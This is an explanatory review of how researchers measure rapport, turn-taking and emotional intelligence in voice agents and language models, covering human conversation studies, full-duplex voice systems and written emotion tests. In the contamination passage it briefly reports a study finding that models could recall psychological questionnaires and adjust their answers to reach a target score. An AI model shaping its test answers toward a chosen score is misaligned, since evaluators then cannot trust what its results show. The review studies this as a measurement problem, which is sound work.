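# Measuring rapport and social timing in voice agents and robots

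## Rapport, social timing and the agents being measured

A voice agent is a program that holds a spoken conversation. Voice agents take restaurant bookings, tutor language learners, help patients arrange appointments and answer questions inside apps such as ChatGPT, and some speak through a robot or an on-screen character. In conversation, people respond to rapport and social timing as well as to correct answers. Rapport is the state of a conversation in which people pay attention to each other, feel warmly towards each other and coordinate with each other. Social timing is choosing when to speak, stay silent, acknowledge a speaker or give way to suit the people present. Researchers measure both with methods ranging from written tests to live experiments, and these methods do not all support the same conclusions.

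Suppose three friends, Maya, Tomas and Ruth, are planning a week in Portugal with a voice agent on the kitchen table. Maya wants the cheap 6 a.m. flight. Tomas says she always does this, and half a minute later he and Maya are talking over each other about a holiday two years ago. Ruth has gone quiet. The agent has found a ten o'clock flight for eleven euros more. It can announce the flight now, wait for a lull, ask Ruth what she would prefer, or say nothing.

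Four skills bear on that decision. The first is keeping time with a partner, which means starting when the other person has finished, holding back while they think and stopping when they cut in. The second is building rapport, which takes longer and depends as much on what the three friends feel as on anything the agent does. The third is judging when a group needs a contribution. It matters here because nobody has asked the agent anything, so whatever it says now is an intervention, a contribution without a request. The fourth is reducing tension, which takes more than good timing. An agent with flawless timing could mention the ten o'clock flight in the first half-second of quiet and make things worse, because Tomas would hear it as proof that he was right.

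### What rapport consists of

The psychologists Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990) divided rapport into three components in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*. Mutual attentiveness means that each person is absorbed in what the other is saying or doing. Positivity means that they are friendly and caring towards each other. Coordination means that they feel in sync, like the players in an orchestra or a practised sports team.

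Attention, warmth and coordination usually go together, but not always. Teenage boys in a verbal fight attend closely to each other without any warmth. Friends who all rush to tell a newcomer the same funny story are warm but badly coordinated. People crossing a busy street coordinate their movements while paying each other little attention, and old friends in a heated argument can be perfectly coordinated while neither is being nice. Maya and Tomas may well be old friends like these. An evaluator who timed only their pauses might score their quarrel as a smooth conversation, while one who counted only smiles would score it as a bad one.

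The balance between the components shifts as people get to know each other. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal expect strangers to judge rapport mainly by warmth and attention, because they are still forming impressions of each other and rely on politeness. Strangers tolerate clumsy timing, since they have had no chance to learn each other's style. Later on, people don't need to be constantly pleasant and can disagree freely, but they expect the conversation to run smoothly and judge rapport to be weaker when a change of speaker is mistimed or a pause is awkward. Attention matters throughout. Which component matters most also depends on the setting. A doctor taking a medical history needs attention above all, a guest at a party needs warmth, and a management team making decisions needs coordination.

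When this theory was proposed, there was little evidence for its later stages. It drew on everyday experience and on research into how relationships develop, and the studies pooled for it dealt mostly with first meetings. More recent data fit it only in part. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* (Templeton, Chang and colleagues, 2023) examined silences of more than two seconds. Between strangers, these marked disconnection, and outside raters found them more awkward the longer they lasted. Friends had more such silences, and theirs marked moments of increased connection, with more genuine laughter. So strangers do not seem to forgive bad timing as readily as the theory suggests, and between friends a long pause may not be bad timing at all. Perhaps the shared silence is itself a form of coordination. Testing an agent in one short conversation with a new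 user can therefore reveal little about how it would fare after six months of daily use.

On this account, rapport exists only in the interaction. It is not a personality trait, although some people are better at developing it. The agent in the kitchen could have rapport with Ruth and none with Tomas, and a single rapport score for the agent would hide that difference. Rapport also does not require sincerity on both sides. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal note that a person who displays interest and warmth without feeling either can still make the other person feel rapport. They thought coordination was harder to fake, because people have less conscious control over it and because it depends on taking the other's perspective. That reasoning concerned humans, whereas engineers can train a machine's timing directly.

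Researchers can measure these components by counting or timing single behaviours, such as nods or eye contact, or by asking judges for an overall impression of a clip. In one study of teachers that Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal describe, fifteen judges rated ten-second clips for qualities such as warmth. Some clips showed only the face, and others had only speech with the words filtered out. Counting suits attention and positivity in first meetings, but overall judgments are more practical for coordination because it involves so many small movements. To check that judges perceive real synchrony, another team showed judges split-screen videos of mothers with their own children, mothers with unfamiliar children, and spliced pairs who had never interacted. Judges saw more synchrony in the real interactions than in the spliced ones.

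Another problem with counts is that the same behaviour can mean different things. A smile may express anxiety, and eye contact between rivals may be aggressive. Follow-up questions are a familiar sign of good listening, but *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* (2025) raises the possibility that people sometimes ask them in small talk out of politeness or to avoid an awkward silence. An agent that asks many follow-up questions has therefore not necessarily established rapport.

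### Who speaks next, and how soon

In a formal debate the order and length of turns are fixed in advance. In the kitchen nobody hands out turns, and yet people mostly manage to speak one at a time. In 1974 Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, used recordings of natural conversations to explain how. Speakers build their turns out of units such as a word, a phrase, a clause or a sentence, and listeners can usually tell where a unit is heading. Its possible end is a "transition-relevance place", a point at which the floor, meaning the right to speak, may pass to someone else. At each such point the following rules apply in order:

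1. If the current speaker has selected the next one, for instance by asking Ruth a question by name, that person has the right and the duty to speak, and nobody else has.
2. If the current speaker has selected no one, anyone may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If no one else starts, the current speaker may continue.

When the current speaker does continue, the rules apply afresh at the next transition-relevance place, and so on until somebody else takes over.

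With two people, there is little doubt about who speaks next. In groups, Sacks and colleagues observed a bias towards the person who spoke just before the current speaker, so two people can pass the floor back and forth for a long stretch while the others wait. Maya and Tomas select each other with every accusation, which leaves Ruth and the agent waiting. An agent that nobody addresses can enter politely only under the second rule, by starting first when neither Maya nor Tomas has claimed a reply, and a slow agent will always be too late to do this.

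The usual measure of how quickly people respond is the response offset, the time from the end of one person's turn to the start of the next, which is negative when the turns overlap. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, put the typical offset at around 200 milliseconds, but a speaker needs 600 milliseconds or more to prepare even a single word. If both figures are right, listeners must begin preparing a reply while the other person is still talking, which requires predicting how and when the turn will end.

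Critics of this view point out that 41 to 45% of turn changes come after more than 200 milliseconds, which they argue is long enough for the listener to have simply reacted to the silence. Levinson and Torreira reply that even a minimal answer to silence would take about 550 milliseconds. Consonants such as "p" and "t" contain short silences, so a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognise a real one, and choosing between two prepared replies takes another 350. Between 70 and 82% of turn changes in the recordings under dispute happened within 500 milliseconds. Some replies may well be reactions to silence, or to a change of intonation just before it, but most come too early for that. Brain recordings support this conclusion, since people listening to predictable turns showed signs of preparing to respond about 1.2 seconds before the end.

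The 200 milliseconds are a typical value, and timing varies widely around it. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* summarises a study of answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The mean offset was 208 milliseconds, but the averages for individual languages ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. The review *Human turn-taking development* (2025) cites a later analysis of 24 languages with an average of 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that about half of the silences in recorded conversations among speakers of Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language, lasted longer than 0.9 seconds. An agent with one fixed delay will therefore seem too quick to some people and too slow to others.

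Overlap is also normal. In 38 hours of American telephone calls, Levinson and Torreira found that two people spoke at once less than 4% of the time, although about 30% of turn changes involved some overlap, most of it very brief. Of 200 overlaps they examined closely, 73% involved a brief word of agreement or a backchannel, which is a short signal such as "mhm" that shows listening without taking a turn. An evaluator who marks every overlap as an interruption would penalise an agent for showing that it is listening.

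Gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome answers, and in experiments people begin to suspect such an answer at about 600 milliseconds. *Whose turn is it anyway?*, a study of delay in video calls, likewise notes that people may take silence after a question as a refusal or as a sign that an awkward reply is coming. An agent can therefore sound reluctant when it is slow only because of computation. Answering faster is not always better, however. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, argue that the right response timing depends on the speaker's intent. When a speaker trails off in a question and falls silent for a second and a half, they may want an immediate answer, or they may still be thinking and not want to be interrupted.

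### Agents that wait for silence and agents that do not

The oldest common design is the cascade, a chain of separate programs. In the first version of ChatGPT's voice feature, one model transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). The transcript can lose what the voice conveyed, such as hesitation or annoyance, and each handoff adds delay. Later systems used a single model to take in and produce audio, which made them quicker, but many still worked in turns. These turn-based models rely on a separate voice-activity detector, which distinguishes speech from silence, to mark the end of the user's turn (Fang, Guo and Feng, *BayLing-Duplex*, 2026).

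Silence is a poor guide to whether someone has finished speaking. Levinson and Torreira cite a finding that the pauses people leave within their own turns are on average about 140 milliseconds longer than the gaps between speakers. A short silence threshold will therefore cut off people who have paused to think, and a long one delays the reply enough to make it sound reluctant. Developers have looked for better cues. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Audio real-time voice model*, which documents an earlier system, describes "semantic" turn detection as well as the purely acoustic kind and a manual mode. It also describes a "full-duplex connection", but a model can still take turns even when its connection carries sound in both directions at once.

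In the stricter sense of "full-duplex", the model itself listens and speaks at the same time. The newsletter article *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (2026) compares the change to moving from a walkie-talkie to a telephone. The model keeps choosing whether to talk, wait, interrupt or say "mhm", so the system doesn't need a detector to decide when the user's turn is over. The French laboratory Kyutai presented its full-duplex model Moshi in 2024, and in 2026 larger companies combined the idea with more capable models and brought it to a mass audience.

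On 11 May 2026, the start-up Thinking Machines announced a research preview (SiliconANGLE, *Thinking Machines drops a new, highly responsive model designed for humanlike interactions*, 2026). Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* says the system works in "micro-turns": it processes 200 milliseconds of incoming sound, video or text, generates 200 milliseconds of output, and repeats. Silence and overlap therefore become part of its input. A turn-based model takes in nothing new while it is generating a reply, unless someone interrupts it. If such a model began to announce the ten o'clock flight, it would miss Ruth's groan. The 200-millisecond slice determines how often the model can change course, which is different from the 200-millisecond gap between human turns. Its replies may come later, and the company's own benchmark figure for its delay in taking a turn was 0.40 seconds.

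OpenAI put GPT-Live into ChatGPT on 8 July. The company says the model decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or call on a tool, but it has not published details of the architecture. More than 150 million people a week were using ChatGPT's voice and dictation features at the time, a figure that only roughly indicates the potential audience because it includes dictation. In September OpenAI opened the model to outside developers, and its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists telephone agents among the uses. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, now names GPT-Live-1.1 as one of the models behind the feature.

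Alibaba followed with Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live on 30 November. According to the Qwen team's statement, carried in 第一财经's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live 正式发布* (2026), users can add information while the model is answering and it will adjust its reply. A fuller news report, 凤凰网's *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026), describes two streams on a common timeline, one for the user's speech and one for whether the model is speaking. The model controls both what it says and when, and it can use the context to recover after stopping by mistake or talking over someone. Developers can use a preview version.

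All three systems keep the conversation going while a second model handles slow work in the background. This matters for measurement because the foreground model may have excellent timing while the background model is wrong about the flight, or the reverse.

An embodied agent, meaning a robot or an on-screen character, can also use gaze, facial expressions and gestures to manage turn-taking. A speaker can choose who talks next with a look, and in the ten-language study people answered faster when the questioner was looking at them. A robot in the kitchen could silently invite Ruth to speak by turning to her, but it could also look at the wrong person. Alibaba's announcement mentions robots and digital humans among the intended uses. The Thinking Machines model takes in video, while GPT-Live launched without live video.

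In a group, the larger difficulty may be whom the agent listens to. OpenAI says ChatGPT has improved at focusing on the user's voice when there is background noise, such as nearby conversations. This suits one person on a busy street, but at the kitchen table, with Maya as the user, ChatGPT could treat Tomas and Ruth as background noise.

### Reliability and validity

The reliability of a voice agent's or robot's score is separate from its validity. Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result across raters, items or occasions. Validity is the degree to which the score supports the conclusion drawn from it. For example, a stopwatch measures response offsets very reliably, but its readings are not evidence that a pause was welcome.

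Shamsaie and Modarressi measured how reliably people labelled their benchmark for conversational timing. At least three annotators labelled what each speaker intended and marked when a reply would have been acceptable. They agreed more on the acceptable times than on the intentions, with Krippendorff's alpha values of 0.84 and 0.73 respectively (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Shamsaie and Modarressi also ran every system three times on each episode and kept the median score to limit the effect of a single unusual run.

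Validity takes more work to establish, and three questions apply to every method. The first is whether the method covers the skill being measured. Thinking Machines argues that existing benchmarks do not adequately capture what its system can do, such as speaking up when something changes in view or correcting a learner's pronunciation while the learner is still talking. The company has an interest in saying so, but the gap is real, because a test that only asks for replies to finished questions cannot measure how well an agent judges when to interrupt. A test with one speaker would also leave out most of the problem in the kitchen scene.

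Shamsaie and Modarressi compared scores from their new method with separate human judgments and found a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Older metrics, which count a reply as right or wrong depending on whether it falls inside a fixed time window, reached 0.46. The difference is large, but the new method has an advantage in this comparison because it uses human annotations of timing, and two measures can also agree because they both miss the same things.

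Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal pooled studies of how strongly a person's smiles, nods, gaze and posture correlate with the impression that person makes on a partner. The results varied with the study design. When researchers controlled the behaviour and the meeting was live and fairly natural, the average correlation was .29 in helping relationships such as therapy and .33 elsewhere. When they controlled the behaviour but used role-play or a partner on video, the averages fell to .18 and .16. In live studies where they did not control the behaviour, the averages were .15 and .18. Some of these averages rest on only two or three studies, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a weak effect may be due as much to how researchers staged the conversation as to the behaviour they were studying.

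## Written tests of emotional intelligence

The cheapest way to examine an agent's social skill is a written test, which scores the agent's answers to a fixed set of described situations and needs no live partner. Psychologists designed such tests for people. Most of these tests treat emotional intelligence as an ability, like reasoning with numbers, rather than as a pleasant personality. The psychologists John Mayer and Peter Salovey divided this ability into four branches: perceiving, using, understanding and managing emotion.

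At the kitchen table, perceiving would mean hearing the irritation in Tomas's voice. Using emotion means letting feelings help with thinking, for instance by recognising that a tense mood is better for checking a booking for errors than for thinking up holiday ideas. Understanding covers what causes feelings and how they develop, such as why "you always do this" turns a complaint about a flight into a complaint about Maya. Managing means changing one's own feelings or somebody else's. *EmoS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the branches as a hierarchy that runs from picking up emotional signals to regulating emotion to reach a goal.

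The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) covers all four branches. In one task, test-takers rate how strongly a photographed face shows each of several emotions. Other tests are narrower and consist of short stories with multiple-choice answers. The examples below are invented but follow the pattern of the real items.

- The Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) has 42 items, most of which describe an event and offer five emotions. Ines has waited two weeks for a medical result, and it shows nothing wrong. Does she most likely feel pride, hope, relief, regret or anger? The answer is relief, because something she feared has not happened.
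- The Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) has 44 items, each with four possible actions. Priya learns that her team held a planning meeting without inviting her. She could say nothing, complain to a friend, ask the organiser what happened or look for another job. Asking the organiser is probably the most effective.
- The Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends) has 20 longer stories, each involving two emotions. Daniel drives home after leaving his daughter at university. His throat is tight and he avoids looking at the empty seat, yet at the petrol station he tells the cashier about her scholarship. The best answer is "sadness and pride".
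- The Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo) is set in the workplace. In its Regulation part, a client rejects your draft and you pick the two thoughts out of four that you would have. "Half of this is reusable" and "clients often change their minds" earn credit, while "I am useless" and "my career is over" do not. In its Management part somebody else is upset, and the five options are to give in, look for a joint solution, compromise, insist or avoid the matter.

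### What makes an answer right

When a test question asks how a character feels, the answer can't be looked up, so test designers have used majority opinion, experts and emotion theory to decide which answer is correct.

*Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) asked test-takers to divide ten points among four emotions, and treated the average answer of 541 students as the correct answer to each item. The score is the distance between the test-taker's answer and that average, so lower is better. For example, if the average is 4 points for disappointment, 3 for anger, 2 for surprise and 1 for relief, and a test-taker gives 2, 3, 2 and 3, the score is the square root of (4 − 2)² + (3 − 3)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 3)², or about 2.8. The students' own average distance was 2.79, and GPT-4 scored 1.89, better than 89% of them.

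Under this rule, a person who notices what most people miss loses points. The rule also suits language models, which learn what people typically say from vast amounts of text. A model can also score near the human average without answering the way people do. Alpaca and Vicuna, two early open models, scored slightly above the human mean, but the items they did poorly on bore almost no relation to the items people did poorly on.

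Experts set the answers for the STEM, and scorers can mark the MSCEIT against either experts' answers or the majority's. Expert scoring is less likely to reward a popular mistake. However, someone has to choose the experts, and those with the same training may share blind spots. Their answers also record what they would advise, without evidence of what would happen if someone followed the advice.

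The STEU's correct answers come from appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion follows from how a person judges an event, such as whether it is welcome and who caused it. GECo Management uses a theory of conflict that specifies when each of the five approaches is best. Each approach is correct in four of the 20 items, so avoiding the matter is sometimes right, which is useful to test in an agent that may do best to stay quiet. But answers derived from theory depend on the theory being right, and they assume that a situation feels much the same to everyone. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked nine annotators to look for STEU items whose answer might reasonably depend on who the person was, and dropped nine of the 42 items because at least a fifth of the annotators had doubts about them.

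### Six models, five tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) published the best-known comparison of models with people on these tests in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*. In December 2024 and January 2025, they gave the STEM, the STEU, GEMOK-Blends and the two parts of the GECo to DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365, ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-o1. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for the people in the studies that first validated the tests.

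The table gives the averages that Schlegel and colleagues report, beside the score that random guessing would earn.

| Test | Basis of the right answer | Guessing | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Experts | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| STEU | Appraisal theory | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Theory and research on emotional cues | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| GECo Regulation | Helpful and unhelpful ways of thinking | 50% | 56% | 86% |
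| GECo Management | Conflict theory | 20% | 45% | 75% |

Even the weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76%, so the result does not depend on one strong model. The size of the lead is less certain. On GECo Regulation, one helpful thought out of two earns half a point, so the human average is barely above what guessing would score. Perhaps people reported what they would actually think after a rejection, as the instructions ask, while the models chose healthy thoughts.

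The human figures also came from older samples of 112 to 200 people, many of them students. When Schlegel and colleagues later gave new participants the original tests, with shortened versions of the STEM and STEU, they averaged 62%, which would cut the models' lead from 25 percentage points to 19. Schlegel and colleagues also report very large effect sizes, between 1.1 and 4.1 standard deviations, but they calculated these by treating 60 runs of six models as 60 separate test-takers. Ten runs of the same model are closer to one person taking the test ten times, so the percentages are a safer guide than the effect sizes.

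In the second phase, ChatGPT-4 wrote a new version of each test. The researchers first told it the answers to the items it had got wrong, then asked for new items with their correct answers, and revised the prompts until the output had the right form. To check for copying, they had 434 people rate how similar the new scenarios were to the originals on a seven-point scale. Of the 105 new scenarios, 12% scored 5 or more against at least one original, mostly because they shared a situation, such as nerves before a presentation.

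Five groups of 90 to 97 English speakers in Britain and the United States (467 people in all) then each took the old and new versions of one test. Participants also rated how clear and realistic the items were, sorted the scenarios into piles by content, and took a vocabulary test and a second emotional intelligence test.

An ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference because the sample is small. Schlegel and colleagues therefore also ran equivalence tests, which check whether any difference falls within a margin fixed beforehand. The margin was 0.2 standard deviations for averages and 0.15 for correlations. Only difficulty was equivalent by this standard, with people scoring 62% on the old tests and 63% on the new ones.

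That match is partly a coincidence of averaging, because one of ChatGPT's tests was easier than the original and another was harder. People scored 93% on its version of the STEM and 69% on the original, but only 47% on its version of GEMOK-Blends and 68% on the original. On several of the new GEMOK-Blends items, few people chose the answer ChatGPT had marked correct. The scores don't show whether those items are difficult or ChatGPT got its own answers wrong.

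Other differences were small, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish equivalence. The new tests correlated slightly less with vocabulary (0.14 versus 0.24) and with the second emotional intelligence test (0.24 versus 0.32), and people sorted the new scenarios into slightly fewer piles. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the team's summary for general readers, describes the new tests as similar in reliability and validity, which is a stronger claim than the equivalence tests support.

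The average correlation between a person's scores on the original and new versions was 0.46, ranging from 0.27 for GEMOK-Blends to 0.74 for GECo Regulation. Schlegel and colleagues call this strong, although the scores share only about a fifth of their variance. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the items in a test rank people, was only 0.41 for the short STEU and below 0.6 for every original except GECo Regulation. Tests this unreliable could hardly correlate much more strongly. So ChatGPT-4 probably produced tests that measure roughly the same thing as the originals, but they would still need the usual trials with people to weed out bad items.

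### Newer models, and tests with sound and pictures

All six of those models are now old. On the 33 STEU items that Fang and colleagues kept, the best of 15 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 91% right. They mainly studied the effects of giving a model a memory of its user, so they added a short profile of a user who was either wealthy and well connected or facing hardship. The profile was irrelevant because the test questions were about other people. Claude's score still fell to 80% with the privileged profile and 77% with the disadvantaged one. Llama 3.2 90B's score fell from 85% to 65% and 62%, respectively. Most of the other models changed less, and a few improved.

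A voice agent that has stored facts about Maya may interpret the same quarrel differently from one that has not. This weakens one argument for using models in emotional work, Schlegel and colleagues' suggestion that a model can perform at its best every time, whereas people's skill varies with mood and tiredness.

Models from 2026 have taken a test of the same format, though it measures professional judgement rather than emotional intelligence. *Artificial Professionalism* (Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues, 2026) gave six free chatbots, including versions of GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, a practice paper that British doctors use to prepare for specialty selection. The chatbots averaged 66%. They scored 80% when choosing three suitable actions from a list and 57% when putting four or five actions in order.

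Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the models recognise suitable actions but struggle to prioritise them. However, part of the gap comes from the scoring. A ranked action earns a mark only if it is in exactly the right place, so guessing would earn about 21% of the ranking marks, compared with up to 38% on the lists.

Spoken tests are harder than written ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a test of about 4,000 dialogues, spoken in synthetic voices, that covers all four branches of emotional intelligence. The model hears a dialogue and grades the emotional intelligence of the final reply from 1 to 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right grade 54.0% of the time and GPT-4o-Audio 52.6%, compared with 86.0% for six graduate students and 26.4% for guessing. GPT-4o-Audio did well at tracing an emotion to its cause (76.3%) but was close to chance (29.5%) on how an emotional state helps or hinders a mental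 task, which is part of the "using" branch.

On 531 examples taken from YouTube videos, Gemini fell to 43.3% and GPT-4o-Audio to 36.0%. Real speech has background noise and false starts, so a score on clean synthetic voices probably overstates a voice agent's ability. These are also older models. The correct grades in the synthetic set came initially from another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which wrote replies at four intended levels of quality before experts selected among them, so some of the "errors" may be disagreements with DeepSeek.

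*PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models on video. It has 1,000 questions, such as what a person needs or how to respond, about 630 recorded episodes. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 85.7%, Claude Opus 5 82.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 81.1%. Five people who answered a sample of 300 questions averaged 84.8%, so the best models score about as well as people overall.

Models have not caught up with people on timing, where the best model scored 66.7% and people scored 79.4%. Hu and colleagues also had the models explain their choices, and used another model to check the explanations against the video. Half of the correct timing answers came with explanations that the video contradicted or barely supported, compared with 8% of correct answers to other single-choice questions. Extra training on similar questions improved one small model's overall score from 48% to 73%, but its timing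 score fell from 40% to 35%. A good average score on this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that an agent knows when to speak.

### What the scores predict in people

If these tests measure emotional skill, people who do well on them should tend to have better relationships and work better with others. Mayer and colleagues hold that emotional intelligence predicts work performance and the quality of relationships, even after accounting for other kinds of intelligence. Hendel and Brysbaert (2026) reply in *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests* that test developers have struggled to provide strong evidence that their tests predict these outcomes better than an ordinary intelligence test.

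In one study, 227 adults aged 30 to 60 took four emotion tests, including 25 items from the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU), along with tests of vocabulary and general knowledge. They also answered questions about their friendships, satisfaction with life, social confidence and interest in jobs that involve people. The emotion tests correlated with one another and with vocabulary and knowledge. They did not correlate with how well people said they read emotions, or with how well their social lives were going. In earlier work by the STEU's developers, STEU scores had a correlation of 0.5 with vocabulary.

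Hendel and Brysbaert discuss a meta-analysis by Murphy and Lilienfeld of 85 studies with more than 14,000 participants. People's ratings of their own ability to read emotions correlated only 0.10 with their test results, or 1% of the variance. Murphy and Lilienfeld conclude that people judge their own ability poorly, but Hendel and Brysbaert suspect that the tests mostly measure general intelligence. Both may be partly right, since even people's estimates of their own intelligence correlate only 0.29 with measured intelligence. Reports from friends and colleagues would be better evidence than self-ratings.

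Schlegel and colleagues cite research in which people who knew more about emotions and how to regulate them came across as warmer and more competent during conflicts at work. Ahmed and colleagues cite findings that situational judgement tests, the broader category that includes the STEM, predict professional behaviour better than academic results alone. These findings are a reason not to dismiss written tests of emotional intelligence, but the tests are less firmly linked to social success than their name implies.

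The link to vocabulary is a particular problem for language models, because vocabulary is the ability they are most likely to have. A strong correlation between test scores and social skill in people would not carry over to machines either. Someone who knows that Priya should talk to the organiser has usually also spent decades hearing tones of voice, waiting for openings and watching expressions change. A model can have the knowledge without that practice, and *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reports this kind of split between perception, cognition and interaction.

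### What the written format leaves out

The kitchen scene could become a test item: "Maya and Tomas are arguing about an early flight, and Ruth has stopped talking. What should the assistant do?" Most current models would probably choose well, but the wording of the item already includes Ruth's silence. In the kitchen, an agent would have to notice that she had stopped speaking while Maya and Tomas talked over each other. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that their tidy stories may not capture the ambiguity and incompleteness common in natural conversations.

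The item also supplies the options, and an answer such as "Ask Ruth what she would prefer" is easier to recognise in a list than to think of. Hu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash did better than Claude Opus 5 on multiple-choice questions about what people needed, but when the models had to answer in their own words, Claude gave a complete answer to 69% of 35 questions and Gemini to 29%. The options can also reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored 64% on the video test without seeing or hearing the videos, and 77% with them.

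Written tests also don't score response time. A model that takes ten seconds to choose the right response gets full marks, although in conversation a pause of well under a second can sound like reluctance. Each item ends once the model answers, so Ruth cannot reply "don't drag me into this", and the test-taker never has to recover from a reasonable choice that went badly. Because the test has only one turn and one participant, rapport cannot develop.

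The answers may also be in the training data. The complete STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends items are available online. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and found that models could recall the questions and how they were scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. *GenPT* (2026) found strong evidence that models' training data included the pictures used in classic projective tests, in which people describe what an ambiguous image suggests to them.

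Neither study looked at the emotional intelligence tests, and memorization is unlikely to explain all of the models' success. Schlegel and colleagues could not reprint the GECo Regulation items because they are copyrighted, yet the models scored higher on that test than on any other. But a test-taker can guess that "my career is over" is the unhelpful thought without having seen the item before.

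Written tests are useful mainly for ruling out unsuitable agents. Schlegel and colleagues argue that an agent must reason accurately about emotions to be useful in settings such as healthcare or customer service. An agent that cannot pick the helpful response from a list, with unlimited time, is unlikely to come up with it in the middle of an argument. A low score is better evidence that an agent will fail to calm a dispute than that it will mistime its pauses, since people time their pauses well without being able to explain how.

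Written tests are also cheap and repeatable. An evaluator can run one overnight, change a single thing and run it again. Fang and colleagues isolated the effect of a user profile this way. The same comparison with live volunteers would take hundreds of conversations, each of them different. The evaluator has to test the right model, since a written score may describe a voice agent's background model and not the one that controls when the agent speaks.

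## Do test scores predict conversation?

A written test is a useful guide to conversation only if the models that score well on it also reply well. Three teams have checked this, each by scoring the same six to nine models on questions with fixed answers and on the replies they give. One team found a weak negative relation between the two scores, another found almost none, and the third found a fairly strong positive one.

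### Nine models, two rankings

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, by Lv, Chen and colleagues, makes the comparison closest to the written tests. Its Functional Affective Competence and Empathy Test (FACET) has 480 items, each in English and Chinese. Three hundred have fixed answers. In most of these, the model picks an emotion from a list of 62. In the rest, it chooses the best response to a social dilemma or grades the severity of a suicide risk. The other 180 items are messages from upset users, and the model writes a reply to each.

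A language model compared the replies two at a time and picked the better one in each pair. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the winner of each contest gains points and the loser loses points, and beating a strong opponent earns more than beating a weak one. In chess, a player with a 200-point lead should score about 76% against the opponent. FACET uses a variant that also accounts for how clear each win was, so its points don't convert into win rates as neatly.

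These are the English results:

| Model | Accuracy on fixed answers | Place | Rating of replies | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 1 | 1041 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 2 | 949 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 3 | 1079 | 6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 49.7% | 4 | 1080 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 47.1% | 5 | 1089 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 46.9% | 6 | 1263 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 7 | 1164 | 2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43.7% | 8 | 1150 | 3 |
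| Qwen3-235B | 39.8% | 9 | 891 | 9 |

GPT-5 ranked second on fixed-answer questions and eighth on replies, while Kimi-K2 ranked sixth on the questions and first on replies. GPT-5 won 1.4% of the judge's direct comparisons between the two, excluding draws. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the two rankings is −0.32, where −1 would mean the exact reverse order. In Chinese, the correlation is −0.30.

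The English correlation of −0.32 doesn't establish that models with better recognition write worse replies. If the two abilities were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about four times in ten. Removing just one model, Qwen3-235B, which came last on both lists, changes the correlation to −0.88. The Chinese result adds little, because it comes from the same nine models, translated versions of the same items and the same judge. The data do make a strong positive relation unlikely, at least under this judge.

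The average also combines kinds of question that give different results. Scores on the social dilemmas, where the model chooses what to say or do, rise with the rating of replies (rank correlation 0.54 in English and 0.67 in Chinese). In English, the other four parts of the test all have negative correlations, between −0.2 and −0.5. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from picking out one part of five after seeing the results, and seven of the nine models are within three questions of each other on the English dilemmas. But choosing a good response plausibly has more in common with conversation than naming a feeling does.

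In English, GPT-5 came second at helping users manage their emotions, but last at sounding natural and at matching the user's tone. Lv and colleagues say it tends to acknowledge the feeling briefly and then offer several solutions. The judge is instructed to favour everyday speech and penalise replies of more than 300 words, which counts against this style. A user who wanted a plan might have ranked GPT-5 higher.

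All nine models had trouble with hidden emotions, where a speaker's words don't match what they feel. If Ruth said "No, six in the morning is lovely", a model would have to recognise that she was annoyed. The best English score was 38% on hidden emotions, compared with 60% on openly expressed ones. In Chinese, the best scores were 58% and 67%. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining why, and the colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the colleague felt hurt, but the experts' answer was dissatisfaction or aversion.

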